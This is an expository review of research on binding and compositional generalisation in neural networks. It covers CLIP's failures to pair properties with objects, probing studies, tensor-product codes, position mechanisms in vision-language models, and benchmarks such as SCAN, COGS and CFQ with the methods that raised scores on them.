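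A middling score doesn't imply that the model makes mistakes, either. Uselis and colleagues constructed representations from which linear probes read both concepts without error on every combination, although R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.83. Such probes may succeed because they were trained on every combination, as the shape probe in the worked example shows, so the score has to be considered alongside accuracy on held-out combinations. Across these models, R² and held-out accuracy rise together. All of this applies only to pictures with one main object, because a plain sum of properties is the same for a picture of a red square and a blue circle as for one of a red circle and a blue square.

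## Testing whether properties stay attached to the right object

Binding means recording which property belongs to which object when several objects are present. Suppose a layer represents a scene by adding the vectors for the properties in it. For a red square and a blue circle, the total is *u(red) + u(square) + u(blue) + u(circle)*. A blue square and a red circle contribute the same four vectors, so the total is the same and no later layer can distinguish the two scenes.

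A perfect additivity score on single objects therefore says nothing in favour of binding, and it can even count against it. Take the earlier layer that represents each object as (2*c*, *s*, *cs*), where *c* is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and *s* is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. If this layer represents a scene as the sum of its objects, then:

- a red square and a blue circle give (2, 1, 1) + (−2, −1, 1) = (0, 0, 2)
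- a blue square and a red circle give (−2, 1, −1) + (2, −1, −1) = (0, 0, −2)

The layer's representations of the two scenes differ only in the third coordinate, the interaction term that lowered the layer's additivity score. Without that term, the layer would be perfectly additive and would represent both scenes as (0, 0).

The eight-unit phrase book has the opposite problem. It distinguishes a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle, because the two scenes switch on different units. But it has no unit for the blue circle, so it can bind only the pairs it has already seen.

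### Swapped captions and two-object scenes

One way to test binding is to show a model a picture and have it choose between two captions that use the same words but swap the properties. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark of this kind built from annotated photographs. In one of its 28,748 attribute cases, the right caption mentions a crouched cat and an open door, and the wrong caption swaps the two adjectives. CLIP chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two other models of that period, X-VLM and BLIP, scored 87 and 88 per cent.

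Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the weakness to how CLIP is trained. CLIP learns by picking out each picture's caption from a batch of captions. Two captions in a batch rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement, so a model can succeed while ignoring word order. To check this, they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval datasets, and most models lost only a little accuracy. They then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included captions with words swapped and very similar pictures. Its score rose from 62 to 71 per cent on attributes and from 63 to 81 per cent on relations, such as which thing is behind which.

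These gains may overstate the improvement in binding. Many of the wrong captions are absurd whatever the picture shows, such as "the grass is eating the horse", and a model can learn to reject them without using the picture. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, where every combination is equally plausible. The model chose one of five labels for each picture. If the scene contained a red cube and a yellow sphere and the right answer was "red cube", the wrong options were "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two labels picked at random.

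CLIP scored 92 per cent on the main test set when the scene had one object, but 31 per cent when it had two. Chance is 20 per cent, but a model that recognised the colours and shapes but not how they were paired could rule out the two random labels and guess among the other three, which would score 33 per cent. CLIP's errors fit this description, since only 1.5 per cent of them had both the colour and the shape wrong. Fine-tuning on 14 of the 24 combinations raised accuracy on those to 87 per cent, but lowered it to 0.25 per cent on the eight combinations in the main test set. A score so far below chance suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned to prefer familiar labels.

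### Where CLIP loses the pairing

A model can fail these tests because its picture vectors don't encode which property belongs to which object, because its caption vectors don't, or because the two encode it differently. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses linear probes to distinguish these possibilities. Each probe learns to name the property of one kind of object, such as the colour of the cube, from CLIP's vector for a two-object scene, with separate probes for pictures and captions.

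| Test | Coloured shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between swapped captions | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Probe on picture vectors | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Probe on caption vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing between swapped captions after a linear map | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The probes chose among eight properties, so random guessing would score about 0.12. That baseline is too low, because a probe could be right half the time by detecting only which two colours were present. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still scored 0.66 for pictures and 0.85 for captions. The score of 1.00 for captions is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

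Their search experiment has a cleaner baseline. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's picture vectors to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape to the picture. Accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, whereas accuracy with an untrained CLIP stayed at chance.

The last row of the table shows the effect of multiplying every caption vector by one learned matrix before comparing it with the picture. Both encoders stayed frozen, so the matrix could only rearrange information that was already there. Koishigarina and colleagues concluded that both encoders keep track of which property belongs to which object but encode it in ways that do not match. Early tests had suggested that CLIP discards this information, in which case the encoders would need retraining. The matrix helped less on photographs, raising CLIP's score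 on the attribute cases in ARO from 0.63 to 0.69, and it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary single-object recognition.

None of this shows that CLIP can bind a new pair of object and property. A probe needs examples of red cubes to learn to answer "red" for cubes, and Koishigarina and colleagues note that their matching test, unlike the one used by Lewis and colleagues, does not measure generalisation to new combinations.

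Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined this gap. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of one vector per object. For pictures of two animals, such sums had an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for an untrained encoder. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave a good match for the edited scene's vector. After they subtracted the vectors for the individual properties from each picture's vector, probes could no longer identify the properties (accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.05) but could still identify whole objects (0.96 to 0.85). CLIP's vectors therefore contain something like the third coordinate in the example above, which remains when the additive part is removed.

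Uselis and colleagues next tested whether this extra part follows a rule. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of the objects' properties, then tested them on scenes made only of held-out objects. Accuracy for properties was above 80 per cent once the training data covered more than 30 per cent of objects, but accuracy for whole objects never exceeded 20 per cent on CLIP's picture vectors. Other kinds of predictor gave similar results. A rule too complicated for all of these predictors could still exist, but the simpler explanation is that CLIP's object vectors depend partly on a separate learned adjustment for each familiar pair. If the picture and caption encoders each learn their own adjustments, there is no reason to expect their vectors for a new pair to match.

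### Tensor products

Smolensky's tensor products are a rule that extends to new pairs of elements (called fillers) and positions (called roles). In a scene, the fillers are properties such as colours, and the roles can be the objects' places.

For example, let red be 1 and blue −1, and let square be 1 and circle −1. The object on the left has the role vector (0.6, 0.8) and the object on the right has (0.8, −0.6). These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If red is on the left and blue is on the right, the colour part of the scene is (0.6, 0.8) − (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4).

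| Scene | Colour part | Shape part |
|---|---|---|
| Red square on the left, blue circle on the right | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Blue square on the left, red circle on the right | (0.2, −1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

The dot product of the colour part with the left role vector gives the colour on the left. In the first scene this is −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, which means red. In the second it is −1, which means blue. Every number in the table depends on both objects, but we can still fully recover the pairing, and the multiplication works equally well for pairs the network has never seen.

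Colour and shape still add up at each position, so this code would get a perfect additivity score on single objects in a fixed place. But position interacts with the other properties, so a network with this code would score lower on datasets such as dSprites, where position also varies. Some of the non-additive structure in pretrained image models may therefore help with binding, although R² cannot show whether it does.

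The roles have to distinguish one object from another. Lewis and colleagues trained a role-filler encoder for labels to match CLIP's picture vectors, and on two-object scenes it scored 20 per cent, which is chance. Its roles were "adjective" and "noun", so its vector for "red cube" was just a "red" vector plus a "cube" vector. Suppose a model scores labels by their dot product with the picture's vector. With additive label vectors, the scores for "red cube" and "yellow sphere" always have the same total as those for "red sphere" and "yellow cube". The two correct labels cannot both beat the two swapped ones, however well the picture's vector records the pairing. (Cosine similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths, which loosens this constraint a little.)

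Ordinary training can produce multiplicative codes. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch to match descriptions of two-object scenes with descriptions of single objects or properties. The test scenes contained only objects held out of training, and the wrong answers were objects with swapped properties. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them before they could reliably bind properties to the right object. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

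Across about 500 such models, the better a model generalised, the more closely its scene vectors fitted a formula with products of property vectors. When fitted to CLIP, the same formula recovered the properties but almost none of the pairings. Compressing a scene into one vector therefore does not by itself make a model fail on new pairs. However, these small models received descriptions in which the properties were already separate, which is easier than finding them in pixels. Encoders trained on simple images gave similar results.

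### Position indices in vision-language models

Many vision-language models cut the picture into patches and pass a separate vector for each patch to a language model, so they never have to compress a scene into one vector. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. It defines binding information as the number of bits a representation provides about which objects are present. For example, suppose every scene contains a square and a circle, one red and the other blue, and the two possible pairings are equally common. A representation that identifies the pairing provides one bit. A plain sum of the properties provides zero bits, because it is the same for both pairings.

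Huang and colleagues estimated this quantity with probes on pretrained vision transformers, a common type of image encoder. The vector that summarises the whole image contained less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together contained nearly all of it. This test is stricter than naming the colour of a given object because it covers every object present.

The language model still has to find the right patches. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They gave the model a picture and a caption that described all but one of the objects, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the last word of the unfinished caption, activations in the middle layers mainly reflected that object's position. Its colour and shape became prominent only in later layers. This suggests that the model first determines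 the object's position and then uses it to look up the object's properties.

Assouel and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head compares a query from the current token with keys from the other tokens, and reads mostly from the tokens whose keys match. The researchers ran the model on a second picture in which two objects had changed places, and copied the output of individual heads into the original run. For some heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, this shifted the answer towards the object at the other position. In a separate test, they kept the positions the same but replaced the object the model had to describe. Copying the output of certain heads from that run, mostly in layers 21 to 27, shifted the answer towards the new object's colour.

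Their strongest evidence comes from swapping the position information of two objects. They averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many pictures, which cancels out most of what is specific to particular objects. They then added this difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from the keys of the other. When asked for the colour of the first object, the model gave the colour of the second. The swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective, depending on the positions, but worked far less well in earlier layers. The position vector acts like one of Smolensky's roles, since it identifies an object regardless of its properties. Simple addition is enough because each patch has its own vector, so the properties of different objects are never added together.

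The same mechanism helps explain some errors. Qwen2-VL did worse when objects shared colours and shapes, and its position information was weaker in those pictures. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's activations in layer 18 with an average from pictures with more distinct objects and the missing object in the same place.

| Grid of objects | Distinct objects | Shared properties | Shared properties, after replacement |
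|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement closed about half of the gap. But it also gave the model the location of the right answer, which would help regardless of what had caused the mistake. The result shows that many errors arise before the model looks up the object's properties, while it is still working out which object the caption has left out. It does not show why shared properties weaken the position information, and all these experiments used one model.

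### Binding errors from 2024 to 2026

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found a similar effect of shared properties in leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 distractors. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder, and accuracy dropped substantially from about 90 per cent with five objects as the number grew. People show much the same pattern when they must answer too quickly to check objects one by one.

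In another test, the models had to list all the objects in a scene. They made more mistakes when the scene had more sets of three like a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where a model can mix up the features and report a yellow X that isn't there. Models did better when a picture was split so that each pair of objects had its own image. GPT-4v, for example, reported all the properties in a puzzle correctly 100 per cent of the time with split images, compared with 85 per cent with a single image.

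Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors are evidence of compositional representations. If every combination had its own separate code, a network shown a green X and a yellow triangle would not mistakenly report a yellow X. The argument is plausible, but it only works if the separate codes are clearly distinct. A network that stored each combination separately but gave similar combinations similar codes could make the same mistakes.

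*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined the representations directly. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects that shared one property had vectors of intermediate similarity. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. This supports Campbell and colleagues' interpretation, though intermediate similarity can arise without exact addition.

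If shared codes cause the interference, a model could avoid it by processing one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model to answer directly whether a picture contained a target, such as a blue H, and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. The training pictures had at most one target. Both copies were nearly perfect on pictures with a single target, but only the listing copy still succeeded when there were several. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct copy had probably learned a shortcut. The listing copy also counted 11 to 15 objects well after training on no more than ten, while the direct copy's accuracy fell to zero. This is weaker evidence about binding, since the direct copy may have failed only because its training included no answers above ten.

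Models still made binding errors in 2026, though the better ones made fewer. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 9,580 questions about photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, such as "What color is the leftmost car?" A wrong answer counted as misbinding if it was correct for another object in the group.

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding, share of all questions |
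|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% |

Only 29 per cent of Gemini-3.5-Flash's wrong answers were misbindings. More often, the model gave an answer that fitted none of the objects in the group.

In all seven models, between 77 and 85 per cent of the misbound answers came from an object next to the right one. Most of the groups had only three objects, so a wrong object picked at random would be a neighbour about 60 per cent of the time. The excess could come from interference between neighbours or from models miscounting positions. A model that mistakes the second car for the third will report the wrong colour even if it has bound every colour to the right car.

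## Holding out combinations in language and program tasks

CLIP encodes familiar pairs of object and property, but it seems to have no rule that extends to new pairs. To detect such a gap, researchers must control what a network is trained on. They split a set of examples so that every part appears in the training data but some combinations appear only in the test data. Artificial languages and short programs suit this well because a grammar generates every example, so researchers know exactly which parts it contains.

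A bad split between training and test data can make a network look less compositional than it is, or more. If a part is rare in training, the network may fail only because it never learned that part. If the test combinations closely resemble the training ones, the network may succeed by treating them as slight variations on what it already knows.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The commands use 13 words and the sequences use six actions.

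| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They tried 180 configurations, with five training runs for nearly all of them. Each network started from random weights and learned only from SCAN, so there was no doubt about what it had seen. The results depended heavily on the split:

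| Split | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | Longer commands with "turn left", which training shows only on its own | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | Longer commands with "jump", which training shows only on its own | 1.2% |

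The random split is an easy test. Accuracy was still about 93 per cent when Lake and Baroni trained on only 4 per cent of the commands, and 54 per cent when they trained on 2 per cent. But even at 2 per cent, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in training, either alone or as half of a longer command. The network mostly had to join two familiar halves, a limited kind of composition.

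Some networks stopped too early on the length split. When Lake and Baroni forced the best one to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. It still did much worse on the longest sequences, so stopping early explained only some of its errors.

The two new-verb splits differ in what the training answers contain. In the "turn left" split, the command "turn left" appears only on its own, but its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left and jump left", so the network gets plenty of practice using LTURN in longer sequences. In the "jump" split, JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump".

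Lake and Baroni compared the network's vectors for different commands by cosine similarity. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), so what the network learned about "walk twice" could carry over to "run twice". The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15, so what the network had learned about other verbs did not carry over to "jump".

The network failed partly because it had seen "jump" only in isolation. People know from English that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but the network had no evidence of this. Lake and Baroni accept this point, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. When Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3 per cent with eight such commands, 77.8 per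 cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. But a learner with a general rule for "twice" should not need 32 examples of a new verb, so the lack of evidence explains only part of the failure.

Even with "turn left", the network's success was uneven. In a typical run, all 45 errors involved commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". An accuracy of 90 per cent hides this sort of gap, which Fodor and Pylyshyn expected from networks.

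### Different abilities and better splits

SCAN's "jump" and length splits test different things. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separate five properties that people tend to group together under "compositionality":

- Systematicity is the ability to recombine familiar parts, as in the "jump" split.
- Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training, such as the long action sequences in the length split.
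- Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the output unchanged.
- Localism means that the value of a part does not depend on what surrounds it. To test it, Hupkes and colleagues make the network process the parts separately first, then check whether the final output changes.
- Overgeneralisation is applying a rule to exceptions, as when a child says "goed". It suggests that the learner has picked up the rule.

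More of any one property is not always better. Localism, for example, is right for arithmetic, where "2 + 3" equals 5 in any sum, but doubtful for natural language, where context changes what a phrase means. Researchers who claim that a network "is compositional" should therefore say which of these properties they tested.

Kim and Linzen (2020) brought the tests closer to English with *COGS*, in which networks translate sentences into logical formulas. The test contains 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure in which it never appeared during training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but is an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". The remaining three are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training but describe subjects in the test,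 as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence does.

Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations. Structural cases were harder than lexical ones. Scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in random seed, so a result from a single run is unreliable.

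Some of the difficulty comes from the answer format. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the formulas strongly affect scores. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a network that correctly identified who did what to whom could still get no credit because it misnumbered a variable.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced hand-picked gaps with a numerical measure. They generated CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them, and trained networks to translate each question into a database query. They also recorded which rules had produced each example. They call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. A good split keeps the atoms similar between training and test and makes the compounds as different as possible. The measure of difference is

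*D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)*

where *p_k* is the share of item *k* in the training data and *q_k* is its share in the test. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The low value makes the result depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose one compound makes up half of the test. It adds 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training data, 0.34 if it makes up only 1 per cent, and 0 if it is absent.

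They then searched for splits with the largest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. Three types of network scored 97 to 99 per cent on random splits of CFQ and 15 to 19 per cent on the high-divergence splits. On SCAN, the same procedure lowered accuracy from about 100 per cent to between 1 and 6. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11 to 22 per cent. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, because anyone who designs a split can raise or lower it by choosing how different the compounds are.

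### Methods that raised the scores

Researchers have since found many ways to get nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out their drawbacks. Some methods add training examples, which probably means longer training of larger models. Others use special architectures that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. Adding examples can also defeat the purpose of a split, because a program that recombines training examples may produce the held-out combinations, leaving the network no need to compose them.

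Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer with a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). MLC trains the network on 100,000 small problems called episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network receives worked examples and must infer what the words mean to answer new queries. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a grammar it had never seen.

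In the test grammar, some words stand for colours and others for operations. For example, "dax" means red, "lug" means blue, and "fep" repeats the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who answered 80.7 per cent of the queries correctly. The network averaged 82.4 per cent when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. On outputs longer than any in the worked examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent.

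These scores are similar partly because Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes, at roughly the rate people had made them. The network got every query right when it gave its most probable answer, which is better evidence of systematic behaviour, although this network came from the most systematic of ten training runs.

They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, changing the meanings of words from one episode to the next so that the network had to work them out from the examples:

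| Test | Transformer with ordinary training | Same transformer with MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| COGS, lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

In the middle column, an ordinary transformer got nearly 94 per cent on the lexical cases in COGS, although the networks of 2020 had averaged at most 35 per cent across all 21 cases. A network that scored zero on the three structural cases could still have averaged 86 per cent. Much of the original failure on COGS must therefore have come from how researchers set up and trained the networks, but the failure on "jump" persisted.

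MLC got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the items in it are new. Training had covered problems like learning a verb from one example and using it in longer commands, but not producing longer sequences. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar success on a smaller scale, in which a meta-trained network handled colour-animal combinations missing from its worked examples.

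These results are consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a single architecture allows both systematic and unsystematic networks, since the same transformer scores 0.7 or 99.8 per cent on "jump" depending on its training. But they refute the stronger view that a standard network cannot behave systematically without built-in symbols.

### Scale and coverage

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether scaling up ordinary training is enough for networks to generalize compositionally. Each task was a mathematical function that combined a few modules, or weight matrices, from a larger set. A weighted sum of the chosen matrices defined a small network, whose outputs were the correct answers. A plain feedforward network received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the small network's output.

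With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the trained networks reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out tasks. They did so for all six ways of describing a task, including one that gave example inputs and outputs without naming the modules. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also generalised better, even though they had more capacity to memorise.

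Scale helped only when the training data included enough of the possible combinations, spread widely enough. Every module has to appear in training, and the combinations have to connect the modules to one another. Suppose training combines A only with B, and C only with D. Redhardt and colleagues proved that different sets of modules can then produce exactly the same training data, so no amount of such data would determine the right answer for A with C. Accuracy fell when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

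Good coverage may not be enough for every kind of task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work showing that models sometimes fail to generalise despite it.

Redhardt and colleagues also used linear probes to read the modules from their networks' activations, and the probes were more accurate on networks that generalised better. In one version they gave the network the list of modules directly, so the information was present at the input, but networks that failed to generalise had lost it by the deeper layers. This connects behaviour on held-out combinations to the representation of the parts, though a correlation cannot show that the networks used the information the probes read.

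### Current language models

The failures from 2017 to 2020 involved small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task. Current language models are hard to test in the same way because SCAN has been public for years, and any model trained on large amounts of English text has read many phrases like "jump twice". *COGITAO* (2025) introduces a set of visual reasoning tasks for testing networks against a known training distribution, and notes that this is impossible for leading models because their training data are secret.

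The finding that even the best language models cannot generalise compositionally, repeated in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), is out of date as a general claim. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models planning tasks, in which the model has to find a sequence of permitted actions that reaches a goal. A plan is a new combination of known actions. They wrote 360 new tasks, since the models might have seen existing ones, and used a program to check each plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program. GPT-3.5, an early model, solved none.

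Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer tasks but remained competitive with the best planning programs. The drop suggests that familiar words had helped, and the model's performance without them is better evidence that it can combine actions by their stated rules. Because the tasks were new, the models could not have recalled particular solutions, though their training data probably included many similar puzzles.

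In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) consider language models unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, despite superhuman results on some tasks. They put the model inside a harness, a program that controls what the model reads at each step. In their preferred design, the model writes code that cuts a long input into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of a language model. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Performance on the long tasks rose in step with performance on the short ones when the model used the harness, but improved less when it didn't.

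The harness works because no single call requires the model to handle anything unfamiliar. The system as a whole is productive in Hupkes and colleagues' sense, but the combining happens in the code and the intermediate results. This leaves open whether a network can combine operations without writing out intermediate results.

### Different sequences that compute the same function

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested this on small transformers with fully controlled training data. Each network receives a list of functions and a string of letters, and must apply the functions in order. "Direct" models learn only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learn to write down the result of each function. In earlier studies of similar tasks, direct models showed limited generalisation in some settings and perfect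 generalisation in others. Pruthi and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two properties of the train-test splits.

They call the first property composition equivalence: two different sequences of functions can produce the same output. Consider three functions. "Sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet (and z with a). Suppose the training data contain each pair of functions in one order and the test contains the reverse order. A network that ignores order will give the answer it learned for the training order. For the string "doable", this happens:

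| Held-out sequence | Correct answer | Answer of a network that ignores order |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then sort | aeo | aeo |
| Shift, then sort | bcefmp | bcefmp |
| Shift, then filter | e | pbf |

All three sequences are new as lists of functions, but filtering and then sorting a string always gives the same result as sorting and then filtering it. The order of shift and sort matters only for strings that contain a z. On random strings of six different letters, the network would be right 100 per cent of the time on the top row, 77 per cent on the middle row, and 3 per cent on the bottom row. On the bottom row, the two orders agree only if both produce an empty string. The network's average would be 60 per cent, which could be mistaken for partial compositional generalisation even though it has learned nothing about order.

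To find equivalences in their own data, Pruthi and colleagues ran every sequence on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched on more than 1 per cent of inputs, and treated each connected group of sequences as an equivalence class. They then measured the share of test sequences whose class also included a training sequence. The 1 per cent threshold is very strict about which test sequences count as new, since it would link even the two orders of shift and filter.

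The researchers used two sets of functions. The first has six random bijections, which are lookup tables that replace each letter with a different one and never use the same replacement twice. Different chains of these tables almost never compute the same function, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates. The second set has six string functions: sort, filter, shift, one that finds the most frequent letter, and two that join strings. Many chains of these functions are equivalent, some on every input and others only on certain inputs. In some experiments, the researchers added an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so moving it within a chain gives a new sequence that computes the same function.

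On random splits of the bijections without the identity function, direct models got every held-out sequence wrong at every chain length from two to six, although they had learned the training sequences and could apply them to new strings. Larger transformers with 12 layers showed the same pattern. Adding the identity function made direct models nearly perfect. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect with or without it.

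For the string functions, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Direct models depended on it almost completely:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained language model, followed the same pattern after fine-tuning. Weak equivalences also affect the results. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on more than 95 per cent of inputs, direct models scored 84 per cent on a split meant to have no shared equivalences. With the 1 per cent threshold, they scored 4 per cent in the same experiment. Removing only near-exact duplicates from a benchmark would therefore have made these models appear to generalise well.

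Part of the drop in the string-function results could come from poor coverage in training. Members of a class tend to end with the same functions, so holding out a whole class may also remove most examples of that ending. The bijection result is less likely to have this confound, because the split was random and every function appeared in training.

That result seems to conflict with the findings of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks also gave only final outputs but generalised to new functions. The tasks probably explain the difference. Redhardt and colleagues' modules add together, so a small change in the mixture changes the output only slightly, and near misses still score well on R². With random lookup tables, changing one table gives an unrelated answer, and only exact matches count. Pruthi and colleagues also used at most 576 training sequences, and more training tasks might have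 helped. Their score of zero therefore shows that direct models can fail completely at chaining operations, but it doesn't show that they always will.

### Coverage shifts and the LiveCodeBench test

The other property Pruthi and colleagues identify is module coverage, which they measure in two ways. The position-wise measure compares how often each function appears at each position in training and in the test. The pairwise measure does the same for neighbouring pairs of functions. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *Σ q · ln(q/p)*, where *p* is a frequency in training and *q* is the corresponding frequency in the test.

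For example, suppose "sort" comes first in 10 per cent of training sequences and "filter" comes first in the other 90 per cent, but each comes first in half of the test sequences. The divergence at this position is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the frequencies matched, and infinite if a function appeared at this position in the test sequences but never in the training sequences. The position-wise measure averages the divergence over all positions.

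As the position-wise divergence increased, accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step models. The skewed sampling also reduced the number of distinct training sequences, from 360 to 50 in the most extreme case. When the researchers corrected for this, the effect of coverage on the string functions was smaller but still significant. Step-by-step models also did worse when the number of functions in the test differed from the number in training, which changes how often each function appears at each position. So their near-perfect scores on random splits do not mean that they can handle any new sequence.

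A model that writes down intermediate steps may not follow them. On the string functions, step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the bijections, which offer no such shortcuts, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of steps.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, on predicting the outputs of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. They chose nine problems for which the benchmark has six different solutions each, and fine-tuned three copies of the model on equal amounts of data. One copy's data included four of the six solutions to each of the nine problems, another's included four solutions to each of five problems, and the third's included no solutions to any of them. Accuracy on the chosen problems rose substantially when training included other solutions to them,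 and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just linking names to answers.

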